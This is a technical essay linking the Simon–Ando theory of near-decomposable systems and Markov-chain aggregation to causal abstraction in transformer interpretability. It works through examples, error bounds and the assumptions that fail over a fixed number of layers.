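# Weak coupling and the aggregation of variables in a neural network's forward pass

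## Background on near-decomposability, transformers and causal abstraction

A system is nearly decomposable when the interactions within its parts are strong and the interactions between them are weak. The idea comes from economics. In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Ando and Simon (1961) showed that such a system behaves roughly like a set of independent subsystems plus one much smaller system with a single variable for each subsystem. They offered this as a justification for economists' existing practice of studying one market and ignoring its weak links to the others.

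Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, now do something similar. They often describe a network with a very large number of internal quantities by a causal model with a handful of variables. It is unclear whether the older reasoning covers this practice. In the systems studied in 1961, one variable can stand for each part with a small error, provided that the parts influence one another only weakly and that each part settles internally much faster than the parts change one another. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, runs through a fixed number of layers and stops, and it has no obvious stage at which its parts could settle.

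### Rooms in a building

Iwasaki and Bhandari's *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* retells the example of a building that Simon used to explain near-decomposability. The building's outer walls insulate it perfectly. The walls between rooms insulate well, though not perfectly, and each room contains several offices separated by thin partitions that hardly insulate at all. Offices in the same room therefore reach a common temperature quickly, while the rooms take much longer to reach the same temperature as one another.

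Suppose four offices of equal size stand in a row, two to a room, at 10, 20, 24 and 30 degrees, and the wall between the two rooms insulates well. After a few hours, both offices in the first room are at about 15 degrees and both in the second are at about 27. After a few days, the whole building is at 21. Two thermometers, one in each room, are therefore enough to track all four offices after the first few hours.

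Each room is a block, a group of variables that we treat as one part of the system. The leakage through the middle wall is the coupling, which is how strongly one block influences another. A room's average temperature is an aggregate variable because it stands for the state of the whole block. Weinberger, in *Near-Decomposability and the Time-Scale Relativity of Causal Representations*, divides the idea into two claims: that over short periods each block behaves almost independently of the others, and that over long periods it depends on them only in an aggregate way.

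The room averages are misleading until the temperature within each room has evened out. If the two offices in the first room swapped temperatures, the 10-degree office would be against the middle wall. The room's average would still be 15, but the gap across the wall would grow from 4 degrees to 14, and heat would cross it three and a half times as fast. Once each room has evened out, the gap is about 12 degrees whichever way the offices started, so the averages are enough to predict the heat flow between the rooms.

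The average is a good enough description of a block because the block reaches a short-run equilibrium, an internal balance, before the other blocks have noticeably affected it. Weak coupling alone doesn't ensure this equilibrium. It only keeps the rooms from disturbing each other while they even out. The building also has time-scale separation, meaning that its blocks settle internally much faster than they change one another.

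### A transformer's forward pass

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). These vectors form a table with one row per token position. The model then passes the table through a fixed sequence of layers. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

A layer has two components, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), and only attention carries information between positions. *MoDeGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, gives the formulas for a typical modern design. If X is the table, with one row per position, the MLP multiplies X on the right by a learned matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies on the right again. Multiplying on the right mixes numbers only within a row, so the MLP handles each position separately. Attention also multiplies on the left,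 by a square table of weights whose entry in row i and column j sets how much position i takes from position j. A layer has several attention heads, each with its own table of weights, and adds up their outputs. In most language models, a mask stops each position from drawing on later ones.

Layers do not overwrite what came before. Each adds its output to the existing state:

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l))

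Here h(l) is the state on entry to layer l, and f_l is what that layer computes from it. The residual stream is the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, an early result can last to the end if later layers add nothing that changes it. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), a theoretical paper on how transformers learn from examples in their input, uses this property in a proof. It joins a shallower and a deeper transformer into one network. Each transformer reads some shared coordinates of the stream and writes only to its own coordinates, and the residual structure preserves the shallower one's output through the remaining layers. The two sets of coordinates they write to are blocks with no coupling between them by construction, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

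The update rule resembles a dynamic system that takes one step per layer, which is why it invites comparison with Simon and Ando's work. The comparison is inexact because the number of layers is finite and each layer normally has its own weights, whereas the law governing heat flow stays the same over time.

### Causal models and interchange interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of others. An intervention sets a variable directly and leaves the rules for the other variables in place. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) treat a neural network as a very detailed causal model whose variables are the activations of individual neurons. They note that researchers can measure and set every one of these variables exactly, which is a large advantage over the study of weather, brains or economies.

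A simple causal model is a causal abstraction of a detailed one when interventions on the simple model match corresponding interventions on the detailed one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the same criterion for when a description such as "this head implements copying" is correct. Identifying corresponding interventions requires an alignment map, a function that maps network states to values of the simple model's variables.

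Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on two pairs of shapes. The right answer is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. The obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, and then compares them. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that it carries out this algorithm. In its first hidden layer, four neurons correspond to the first variable and the other four to the second.

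They test the correspondence with interchange interventions, which run the network on one input (the base) while setting part of its state to the value it takes on another input (the source). For example, the base could be triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is False. The source could be square, triangle, triangle, triangle, where the first pair does not match. The intervention copies the four neurons for the first pair from the source run into the base run. In the algorithm, the same operation changes the first variable to "no match", so neither pair matches and the answer becomes True. If the network's output also changes to True, the network and the algorithm agree on this swap.

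With three shapes and four places there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source, or 531,441 when the two variables take their values from separate sources. The handmade network agrees with the algorithm on all of them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, so here it is 100 percent. If base and source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA measures only ordinary agreement on outputs. Swaps between different inputs are needed to test the network's internal computation.

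Training does not normally produce such a tidy layout. Geiger and colleagues report that when a network learns the same task from data, inspecting its weights gives no indication of whether it implements the algorithm. But a learned rotation of the hidden layer's coordinates can yield an alignment under which it does. Each of the algorithm's variables then corresponds to a subspace, whose directions may each combine several neurons. If subspaces can hold the variables of a simple model, subspaces of the residual stream are natural candidates for blocks, alongside layers and token positions.

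### The link through Iwasaki and Simon

The alignment in the shapes example is a constructive abstraction, because it gathers neurons into clusters, assigns one variable to each cluster, and drops the leftover neurons. Beckers and Halpern (2018) defined constructive abstraction explicitly in *Abstracting Causal Models*, but Geiger and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1994 paper by Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. Simon also worked on the 1961 theorem, and Iwasaki also wrote with Bhandari about the rooms and offices.

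The 1994 paper concerns causal models of systems that change over time. Weinberger explains its approach through one of its examples, a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. Opening the tap further makes the water deeper, which raises the pressure at the bottom and increases the outflow. The size of the drain affects the outflow in the short run, but if the tub reaches equilibrium, the outflow equals the inflow, whatever the size of the drain. The causes that belong in the model therefore depend on the time scale. Iwasaki and Simon treat the fast variables, such as pressure, as fully adjusted to the current depth, while the depth changes slowly. Weinberger argues that this amounts to modelling the tub as nearly decomposable.

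In that work, grouping variables went together with separating time scales. The modern definition of constructive abstraction keeps the grouping but requires neither separate time scales nor weak coupling. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, 99 voters form three groups of 33, and the members of each group respond to campaign advertisements in the same way. Three group totals can replace the 99 votes because of this shared response and because the model permits interventions only on the advertisements. The replacement does not depend on strong ties within the groups. If an intervention could force a single voter's vote, it would no longer be clear what the matching intervention on the simpler model would be.

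Beckers and Halpern also warn against replacing three variables by their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes. The exchanged offices posed the same difficulty, because the same average went with two different flows of heat. Settling removed the difficulty there, but nothing in the definition removes it in a network, so the researcher has to test for it by intervening. A counterpart of the Simon–Ando theorem would be valuable because it would give grounds to expect a good abstraction before anyone had run a swap, and a limit on how bad the abstraction could be.

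### What a theorem for transformers would have to supply

Applying near-decomposability to transformers still requires three things. The first is a replacement for time-scale separation, since the number of layers is fixed. The second is an account of which parts of a transformer are coupled weakly enough to serve as blocks, whether layers, subspaces of the residual stream or token positions. The third is a substitute for the error bounds. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the obvious candidate, but it is an average over the swaps a researcher chose to run, while a bound holds for every case that meets its assumptions.

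Six searches of arXiv found no theorem that extends the Simon–Ando result to transformers. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a theorem may exist elsewhere. They did find several results that each address part of the problem.

The nearest result is in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), on learning a simple causal model from a detailed one. Its error bound applies when every mechanism in the learned model is Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches the distance between any two inputs by at most a fixed factor. The error of the abstraction then grows at most linearly with a quantity that depends on the learned model's parameters. This condition limits how steep the mechanisms are and does not involve weak coupling between blocks. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) has a proposition about chains of models. If a medium-sized model abstracts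 a detailed one with some error, and a small model abstracts the medium-sized one with some further error, the total error is at most the sum of the two, as long as the interventions are compatible across the levels. This would be useful for building an abstraction in stages, but it does not indicate how large the error at any one stage will be.

Other work has the time scales or the blocks but not the bound. *Attention is Just Another Name for Coupling?* (2026) describes an architecture that pools every P tokens into one vector, so its slow part can change at most once per P tokens regardless of training. *Two Heads Are Better than One* (2025) packs many small transformers into a large one and deliberately couples their groups of positions weakly by keeping the attention scores between different small transformers low.

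*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) comes closest to the older mathematics of near-decomposability. It treats the attention weights of image-processing transformers as the probabilities of a random walk from token to token, and finds that tokens from similar regions of an image form metastable groups, which the walk tends to stay within. The theory already covers random walks. As Iwasaki and Bhandari note, Pierre-Jacques Courtois had worked out an aggregation procedure with an error analysis for matrices of probabilities in 1977. However, the random walk repeats the same attention step many times, while a forward pass uses each layer's attention weights only once.

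*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) has the most similar aim. It seeks formal limits on a network's safety-critical behaviour, using a method from physics that describes a system at successively coarser scales. It proposes that a successful scheme should approximate a hierarchy of causal mechanisms that preserves the key counterfactuals from one level to the next.

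## What the Simon–Ando theorem assumes and proves

The theorem concerns systems whose next state is a linear function of their present one. If the row of numbers x(t) holds the state at time t, then

x(t+1) = x(t)P

where P is a square matrix of coefficients that stays the same at every step. The entry in row i and column j sets how much variable i contributes to the next value of variable j. Ando and Simon consider matrices that are nearly block-diagonal:

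P = P* + εC

P* has square blocks along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The number ε is small, and C is a matrix with entries of ordinary size, some of which link the blocks. If ε were zero, the blocks would never affect one another.

A Markov chain is the easiest case to follow. It is a process that moves at random among a fixed set of states, with chances that depend only on its present state. Here x(t) holds the probability of each state, and each row of P adds up to 1. Take a chain with four states in two blocks, {1, 2} and {3, 4}:

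| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| State 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| State 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The chain often switches between the two states of a block, but it can cross to the other block only by moving between states 1 and 3. From either of those states, it crosses with probability 0.01. With ε = 0.01, each block of P* has 0.60 on its diagonal and 0.40 off it. The term εC moves 0.01 from the diagonal entries of states 1 and 3 to the entries that link them.

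### The four stages

The eigenvalues of P, which are 1, 0.990, 0.200 and 0.190 in this chain, are the factors by which certain patterns in the state shrink at each step. The eigenvalue 1 belongs to the final distribution, in which every state has probability one quarter. The eigenvalue 0.990 belongs to the imbalance between the two blocks, which shrinks by about 1 percent per step and takes 70 steps to halve. The other two belong to imbalances inside the blocks, which fall to about a fifth of their size in one step and to less than 1 percent in three.

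P* has the eigenvalues 1, 1, 0.2 and 0.2, so weak coupling changed one of the 1s to 0.990 and barely changed the rest. In general, each block contributes one eigenvalue close to its own leading eigenvalue, and the others stay close to the fast eigenvalues of P*. *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, by Shpak, Stadler and colleagues, restates the theorem to apply it to evolving populations. In this version, the fast patterns of P come as close as one likes to those of P* if ε is small enough, and the system's behaviour then divides into four stages, which Iwasaki and Bhandari name as follows.

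1. Short-run dynamics: each block moves towards its own internal balance, almost as if the other blocks were absent. In the four-state chain this takes about three steps.
2. Short-run equilibrium: each block has reached its internal balance, and the flow between blocks is still too small to matter. This lasts until roughly the tenth step, when the chance of having crossed is about 5 percent.
3. Long-run dynamics: the blocks exchange probability, while the proportions inside each block stay almost constant.
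4. Long-run equilibrium: the whole system has settled. After 500 steps every state is within 0.002 of its final probability.

Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) describes the same sequence using powers of the matrix, whose entries give the chances of moving between states over many steps. After five steps of the four-state chain, the chances of being in states 1 and 2 are 0.482 and 0.488 if the chain starts in state 1, and 0.488 and 0.494 if it starts in state 2. These pairs are almost the same, so the starting state hardly matters inside the block. It still affects the chance of being in state 4, which is 0.012 from state 1 and 0.006 from state 2. After 100 steps, the chances of being in state 3 and in state 4 are each between 0.155 and 0.160 from either start.

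### One variable per block

An aggregate model needs a single rate at which the chain leaves each block. The four-state chain has no such rate for its first block at first, because it leaves with probability 0.01 from state 1 and 0 from state 2. Once the block has settled, its two states are equally likely, and the rate is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.005.

The general rule weights each state's outgoing rates by that state's share of its block's internal equilibrium. For blocks I and J,

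P̂(I, J) = Σ_i v_i Σ_j P(i, j)

where i runs over the states of I, j runs over the states of J, and v_i is the share of state i when block I has settled on its own. For the four-state chain, this gives a model with two states, which stays where it is with probability 0.995 and crosses with probability 0.005. The weights matter as much as the coupling. If the first block's equilibrium put only a tenth of its probability in state 1, the rate of leaving would be 0.001, although the link itself would be no weaker.

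The next table compares the true chance of being in the second block with the chance according to the aggregate model.

| Steps | Starting in state 1 | Starting in state 2 | Aggregate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 0.053 | 0.042 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.317 | 0.312 | 0.317 |

According to the theorem, the blocks are independent in the short run, and one variable per block is enough in the long run. The short-run claim is accurate from the first step. After one step from state 1, independent blocks would give the four states probabilities of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0, compared with true values of 0.59, 0.40, 0.01 and 0. By step 100 the short-run claim no longer holds, because independent blocks would still give the second block zero probability.

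The long-run claim fails at first. After one step from state 1, the aggregate is wrong by a factor of two, and after one step from state 2, it assigns a positive probability to an impossible event. The error falls to 10 to 15 percent after 10 steps and to less than 2 percent after 100. The coupling is just as weak at step 1 as at step 100, so weak coupling alone does not make the aggregate accurate, and the block has to settle first.

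Settling corrects the later rate of crossing but leaves the earlier error in place. A chain that starts in state 1 gains a lead of about 0.006 over the aggregate model, almost entirely in the first three steps, and a chain that starts in state 2 falls behind by about the same amount. The relative error shrinks mainly because the total probability of crossing grows. The aggregate model also crosses slightly too fast, because the leaking state always holds a little less than its half share. For a chain that starts in state 1, the two errors nearly cancel at step 100, so the table shows 0.317 twice.

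Shpak and colleagues describe the system before its blocks settle as "decomposable but not aggregable". Once the blocks settle, the system is both for a time, and in the long run it is aggregable but no longer decomposable. They treat decomposability and aggregability as separate properties, either of which can hold without the other.

An aggregate can also be accurate without weak coupling or settling if the chain is lumpable. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, give the standard definition of a lumpable chain as one in which every state of a block has the same total chance of moving to each other block. In one of their examples, both states of the first block move to the second with probability 0.4, and both states of the second move back with probability 0.7. The coupling is strong, but a two-state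 model is exact at every step from any start. The four-state chain's aggregate would also be exact from the first step if all four states left their block with probability 0.005. Its blocks need to settle only because states in the same block have different chances of leaving it. Dayar and Stewart expect few chains in real applications to be lumpable, which is why the approximate theory matters.

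### How large the error can be

The 1961 theorem guarantees that a weak enough coupling exists, but doesn't give its size. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that what counts as "sufficiently weak" depends on how accurate the approximation has to be, and that some non-zero coupling meets any standard short of exactness. A researcher therefore can't use the theorem alone to determine whether a particular system's coupling is weak enough.

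Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related the accuracy of the approximation for Markov chains to the maximum coupling between blocks and to the blocks' conditioning and indecomposability. The maximum coupling is the largest chance that any state has of leaving its block in one step. Conditioning describes how much the results change when the coefficients change slightly. Indecomposability describes how far a block is from splitting into weakly linked pieces. A block with an internal bottleneck settles slowly, even if it is only weakly coupled to the other blocks.

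Truffet's *Near Complete Decomposability* gives the error of this method as order ε, so halving a small coupling roughly halves the error. Later methods reduce the error to higher powers of ε.

Courtois's test case, which Dayar and Stewart reproduce, is a chain with eight states in blocks of three, two and three. From any state, the probability of leaving the block is at most 0.001. The exact long-run probabilities of the blocks are 0.22253, 0.27747 and 0.50000. The approximation, which weights the outgoing rates by each block's internal equilibrium, gives 0.22252, 0.27748 and 0.50000, with errors only in the fifth decimal place.

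This depends on knowing the small rates precisely. *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* finds that the limiting distributions of such chains are quite sensitive to changes in the transition probabilities. In the four-state chain, if the link from state 3 back to state 1 rises from 0.01 to 0.02, the first block's long-run share rises from one half to two thirds. The long-run shares depend on the ratio of two small flows, so even a small absolute error in one flow can change them substantially.

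Dayar and Stewart's bounds for the eight-state chain also show how loose a guarantee can be when it doesn't use the blocks' internal equilibria. For each pair of blocks, they use only the lowest rate at which any state crosses from one to the other, and leave the remaining probability unassigned. This remainder is never more than 0.0006 per state per step, but it allows the first block's long-run probability to be anywhere from 0.161 to 0.369. The aggregate itself is accurate to four decimal places.

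Other bounds track the error over time. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) gives one in which the error after each step is at most the previous error plus a new contribution. This contribution is the difference between advancing an aggregate state with the aggregate model and then spreading it over the detailed states in the assumed proportions, and spreading it first and then advancing it with P. For the four-state chain, the difference summed over the states is 0.01. If the chain starts with its first block in balance, the bound on the total error after ten steps is 0.1, while the actual error is about 0.011. If it starts in state 1, the initial mismatch adds 1 to the bound.

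A bound like this holds whether or not the blocks ever settle, though it may be too large to be useful. According to *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024), such bounds are tight in general for distributions after a finite number of steps, but not for the long-run distribution.

The most recent work, *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (2026), separates the two sources of error seen in the four-state chain. Its computer-checked theorem bounds a block's mean error and the spread of the errors among its states, each of which contributes to the other. The spread usually tends to decay on its own, because it disappears when the chain leaves the block. The error at any one state is at most the bound on its block's mean error plus a share of the bound on the spread.

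### Systems that do not describe probabilities

Courtois's analysis covers only stochastic matrices, whose rows are probabilities. Iwasaki and Bhandari extended the aggregation procedure to other linear systems and illustrated it with four species that prey on one another. They write the system in terms of rates of change and assume that it is stable, so every pattern decays over time. Each block's aggregate variable is the sum of the variables in the block. Once the block has settled, each variable is a fixed share of that sum, and substituting these shares into the original equations gives a smaller system with one equation per block.

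The procedure requires each block to have one significant root, meaning a single pattern that decays more slowly than all the others in that block. The slowest pattern of every block must also decay more slowly than the second-slowest pattern of any block. This second condition rules out a system in which one block is still settling internally after another block's slowest pattern has decayed.

When a block has several slow patterns, Iwasaki and Bhandari give it several aggregate variables, one for each pattern slower than a chosen threshold. A room with a well-insulated cupboard, for example, would need a second thermometer. The number of variables per block therefore depends on the dynamics and need not be one. They left the error analysis of this more general procedure to future work.

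The theorem assumes a linear system. Fisher and Ando note that, strictly speaking, the theorems were known only for linear relations, although Fisher had since extended the main results to an important class of nonlinear systems.

### What it means to set an aggregate

Settling also matters for causal claims about aggregates. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in which total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A medium total can come from high HDL and low LDL, with a heart disease risk of 0.1, or from low HDL and high LDL, with a risk of 0.8. Setting total cholesterol to medium therefore has no single effect, and Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous. They point out that a randomised trial would not reveal the problem, because it would return one number with no sign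 that the result depended on how the researchers had changed the total.

Averages have the same defect. To raise the average of two variables by 1, we can add 2 to the first, add 2 to the second, or add 102 to one and subtract 100 from the other. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a small model in which this choice determines whether there is any effect at all. X1 influences Y1, and Y2 influences X2, so raising the average of the Xs through X1 changes the average of the Ys, but raising it through X2 does not. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) describes a further ambiguity. Setting an aggregate could mean cutting its components off from their usual causes, or only forcing them to add up to the right total.

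In the four-state chain, the corresponding instruction is "put the chain in the first block". The chance of crossing at the next step is then 0.01 or 0, depending on the state we choose. But if we wait three steps, the chance that a chain still in the first block crosses at the next step is about 0.005 from either start. By then, moves within the block have fixed the proportions of its two states, so the aggregate's value is enough to determine its effect. Waiting also removes the ambiguity about the components' usual causes, because the mechanism inside the block runs undisturbed. The head start remains, but it is no larger than the coupling.

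*The Moving Equilibrium Theorem Again* (Schlicht, 1997) states the general idea for fast and slow variables. If the fast variables x tend to an equilibrium X(y), determined by y, for any fixed value y of the slow variables, then we can replace x by X(y) in the equations for y. Another economist, Eckalbar, had concluded from a set of examples that this substitution is generally invalid. Schlicht replies with a proof for the linear case. If the fast variables are stable by themselves and the reduced system is also stable, then the full system is stable once the fast variables are fast enough, and its slow eigenvalues approach those of the reduced system. A nonlinear version exists, but it requires special functions that limit its scope.

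In a second version of the cholesterol example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a heart disease risk of 0.3, so setting the total has a definite effect on heart disease without any waiting. This is the causal counterpart of a lumpable chain, but it holds for one outcome at a time. A different disease in the same example depends on HDL alone, so setting the total still has no definite effect on it.

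### How causal descriptions depend on time scale

If the effect of an aggregate is well defined only after its block has settled, then a causal model of aggregates is correct only at certain time scales. Weinberger argues that this is true of causal models in general, even those with no explicit reference to time. In an example he takes from Simon and Rescher, rainfall affects wheat yield. We can treat rainfall as an outside cause over a few years, but over a century agriculture affects the climate, so the wheat also influences the rain. The simpler model leaves out the arrow from wheat to rainfall, which is negligible over a few years.

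He uses two operations from Iwasaki and Simon's 1994 paper to move between time scales. Exogenization moves to a shorter time scale by dropping influences that are tiny over a short period and treating slowly changing variables as constants. Equilibration moves to a longer one by treating a fast variable as already adjusted to its causes. The two claims of the Simon–Ando theorem match these operations well. Treating the blocks as independent exogenizes the links between them, and treating each block as one variable equilibrates the variables inside it. In the four-state chain, the first approximation is reasonable for up to about ten steps and the second from about three steps onwards.

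Intervening on a model and then letting it settle can give a different answer from letting it settle and then intervening, a problem Dash (2003) examines in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*. For example, in the equilibrium model of the bathtub from the 1994 paper, only the inflow determines the outflow. If someone holds the water 10 centimetres deeper than before, the pressure at the drain rises, and the outflow is higher for as long as the depth is held there. The equilibrium model predicts no change in outflow because it no longer includes the effect of depth on outflow. For an aggregate, the safe order is to intervene on the detailed system first and then let the blocks settle.

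If a system never settles, the modeller must make interventions on it definite in some other way. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) requires the modeller to specify how each high-level intervention is carried out at the low level, if necessary as a probability distribution over the possible ways. For total cholesterol, the modeller could specify a restricted set of diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. Allowing any diet can raise the abstraction error, so the error depends on both the aggregate and the permitted ways of setting it. An interchange intervention on a neural network also specifies the low-level change, because it takes the detailed values from another run.

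## Which assumptions fail over a fixed number of layers, and which bounds survive

A forward pass violates several of the Simon–Ando theorem's assumptions, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover a transformer. But some of these assumptions matter only to the proof, and weaker ones can replace them.

### The assumptions one by one

Each layer normally has its own weights, so the assumption that the same matrix P is applied at every step fails. The eigenvalues of individual layers are therefore a poor guide to which patterns are fast and which are slow. For example, the matrices A, with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and B, with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0), have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice turns any state into zero. But applying them in turn multiplies one component by 4 with every pair of steps.

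Aggregation does not require a constant operator. *Reductions of discrete Bayesian networks via lumping* (Hoessly, 2024) studies how to combine states in networks of random variables where each variable has its own rule. It relates these reductions to those of non-homogeneous Markov chains, whose transition probabilities change from step to step.

The assumption of linearity also fails. In a linear system, any starting state splits into patterns that evolve separately, and the coupling is the same at every state. In a transformer, an attention head can give a position almost no weight on one input and almost all of its weight on another, so weak coupling is a property of a network together with a set of inputs. A weaker assumption than linearity is often enough. *Formal lumping of polynomial differential equations through approximate equivalences* (Vandin, 2023) gives algorithms for approximately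 aggregating one class of nonlinear systems, with an error bound computed from the states that the reduced model can reach. For treating blocks as independent, a limit on how much each layer can amplify differences between states is enough.

The theorem also requires many steps, and a forward pass has a fixed number. This is partly an advantage, because the pass may end before the small flows between blocks have had much cumulative effect. But it may also end before each block has settled enough for one variable to describe it.

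The architecture doesn't guarantee a gap between fast and slow modes. A weaker form of this gap could still exist if the layers together shrink differences quickly in some directions and preserve them in others.

The assumption of an equilibrium fails because one layer may change a state that the previous layer would have left unchanged. Two runs of a block from different starting states can still converge on each other, even if neither reaches an equilibrium. Aggregation depends on this convergence rather than on equilibrium, because once the runs converge, the block's starting details no longer matter.

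### An error bound that grows with depth

The claim that blocks are nearly independent in the short run carries over to a forward pass. The bound below applies a standard argument to the blocks of that pass. It was derived for this comparison and is not a published theorem about transformers.

Let F_l be the full layer, so that h(l+1) = F_l(h(l)), and let G_l be the same layer without the terms that link different blocks. Suppose that these cross-block terms change the result by at most η at any state the full network passes through, and that G_l multiplies the distance between any two states by at most K, its Lipschitz constant. Because G_l acts on each block separately, K only has to bound the stretching within blocks.

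Start the full network and the decoupled one from the same state, and let e(l) be the distance between them on entry to layer l. The layer stretches the existing distance by at most K, and the missing cross-block terms add at most η:

e(l+1) ≤ K e(l) + η

The error is therefore at most η after one layer, η + Kη after two, and so on. After L layers it is at most

η(1 + K + … + K^(L−1)) = η(K^L − 1)/(K − 1)

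or ηL when K = 1. The next table gives this limit for η = 0.01.

| Layers | K = 0.9 | K = 1 | K = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.01 |
| 64 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 44.5 |

The choice of K makes little difference over 8 layers, but over 32 layers the error bound for K = 1.1 is 2.01, twenty times the bound for K = 0.9, although the coupling is the same. A bound of 2.01 is useless if the states have a length of about 1.

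K = 1.1 is a modest value. A layer adds f_l(h) to the existing state, so if f_l multiplies distances by at most 0.1, the layer can multiply them by up to 1.1. Markov chains avoid this problem because a matrix of transition probabilities never increases the total absolute difference between two distributions, so K = 1. This is why the bound for the four-state chain grew by only 0.01 per step.

*Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (Kang and Gong, 2020) proves the same formula for a single function that a system applies repeatedly. If the two runs also start a distance e(0) apart, that distance adds at most K^L e(0) to the error. The paper also bounds the error for functions made of different parts, which are closer to a transformer. If an approximation changes each part by at most some amount, the error in the output is at most a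 weighted sum of those amounts. Each weight limits how much the final output moves when that part's value moves by one unit.

The layers need not share the same η or K either. An error that enters at one layer passes only through the layers after it, so the bound depends on where a layer with a large K sits. Suppose η is 0.01 at every layer, and K is 1 at 31 of 32 layers and 3 at the other. If the layer with K = 3 comes first, it has no earlier error to stretch, and the bound stays at 0.32. If it comes last, the bound rises to 0.94.

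The argument works for blocks that persist through the network, such as token positions or subspaces of the residual stream. It doesn't work with layers as the blocks, because depth already represents time and cutting the link from one layer to the next would remove the computation.

### Contraction in place of settling

The bound justifies treating blocks as independent, but not replacing a block with one variable. In Simon and Ando's systems, that replacement depends on the block settling. Over a finite number of layers, contraction, in which a function brings any two states closer together, could take the place of settling.

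The contraction would have to be selective. If every layer multiplied all differences by 0.9, the error bound would be small, but only 3.4 percent of any difference between two inputs would remain after 32 layers. The output stage could magnify what was left, but it would magnify the errors too. A network that keeps information to its last layer must have some directions in which differences don't shrink much. For such a network, the previous bound gives roughly ηL at best.

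Aggregation instead requires the layers to preserve the aggregate variable while shrinking the differences between states that share its value. Let r be the factor by which each layer shrinks these internal differences. Take two runs with the same aggregate value and different internal states, and let d be the largest gap that this can produce between their aggregate values in one layer. The next layer adds at most dr to the gap, the one after that dr², and so on. If the layers don't stretch the gap itself, it never exceeds

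d/(1 − r)

This is another derivation, not a published theorem. It simplifies by ignoring any effect of the aggregate values on the internal differences. For the four-state chain, where d is 0.01 and r is about 0.2, the formula gives a head start of 0.0125, close to the difference between the chain's two possible starts in the first block.

A block has to contract fairly strongly to settle before the last layer. If each layer multiplies the block's internal differences by r = 0.5, they fall below 1 percent of their original size in 7 layers. With r = 0.9, this takes 44 layers, more than many transformers have. In a network with 32 layers, r has to be below about 0.87 for a block to settle to within 1 percent by the end. For the block to settle in the first eight layers, so that its aggregate is useful for most of the pass, r has to be below about 0.56.

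The residual stream does not provide this contraction. A layer that adds nothing leaves every difference unchanged (r = 1), and to halve a difference, a layer has to add a change that cancels half of it. Contraction is the opposite of the persistence that lets an early result last to the end of the network, so training would have to produce contraction in some directions and persistence in others.

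Even if a block contracts well, the simple model may need a separate causal rule for each layer. Because the layers differ, both the internal state on which the runs converge and the aggregate's effect on other blocks can change from one layer to the next.

Contraction is unnecessary if d is zero, as in a lumpable Markov chain. *Information-Theoretic Reduction of Markov Chains* (2022) notes that, for a given grouping of states, the lumpable chains form a null set, so a chain drawn at random from a continuous distribution has probability zero of being exactly lumpable. But trained networks are not random draws, and d only has to be small. With d = 0.01 and no contraction, the gap after 32 layers is at most 0.32.

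### Why worst-case constants make the bounds loose

A guarantee has to use the largest K that can occur, and attention can make K very large. Suppose three token positions hold the numbers 0, s and −s. The attention score between two positions is the product of their numbers, and softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The first position holds 0, so all its scores are 0 and it gives each position a weight of one third.

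If the first position's number rises slightly, its weights shift towards s and away from −s. Its attention output rises by 1/3 + 2s²/3 times as much. This factor is 1 when s is 1, and 67 when s is 10. Since s can be any size, no finite K bounds the factor for every input.

Most transformers rescale each position's vector to a standard size before applying attention. This limits s, but a guarantee must still hold for the worst arrangement of vectors of that size. The rescaling can also increase the distances between vectors, because dividing short vectors by their lengths magnifies small differences.

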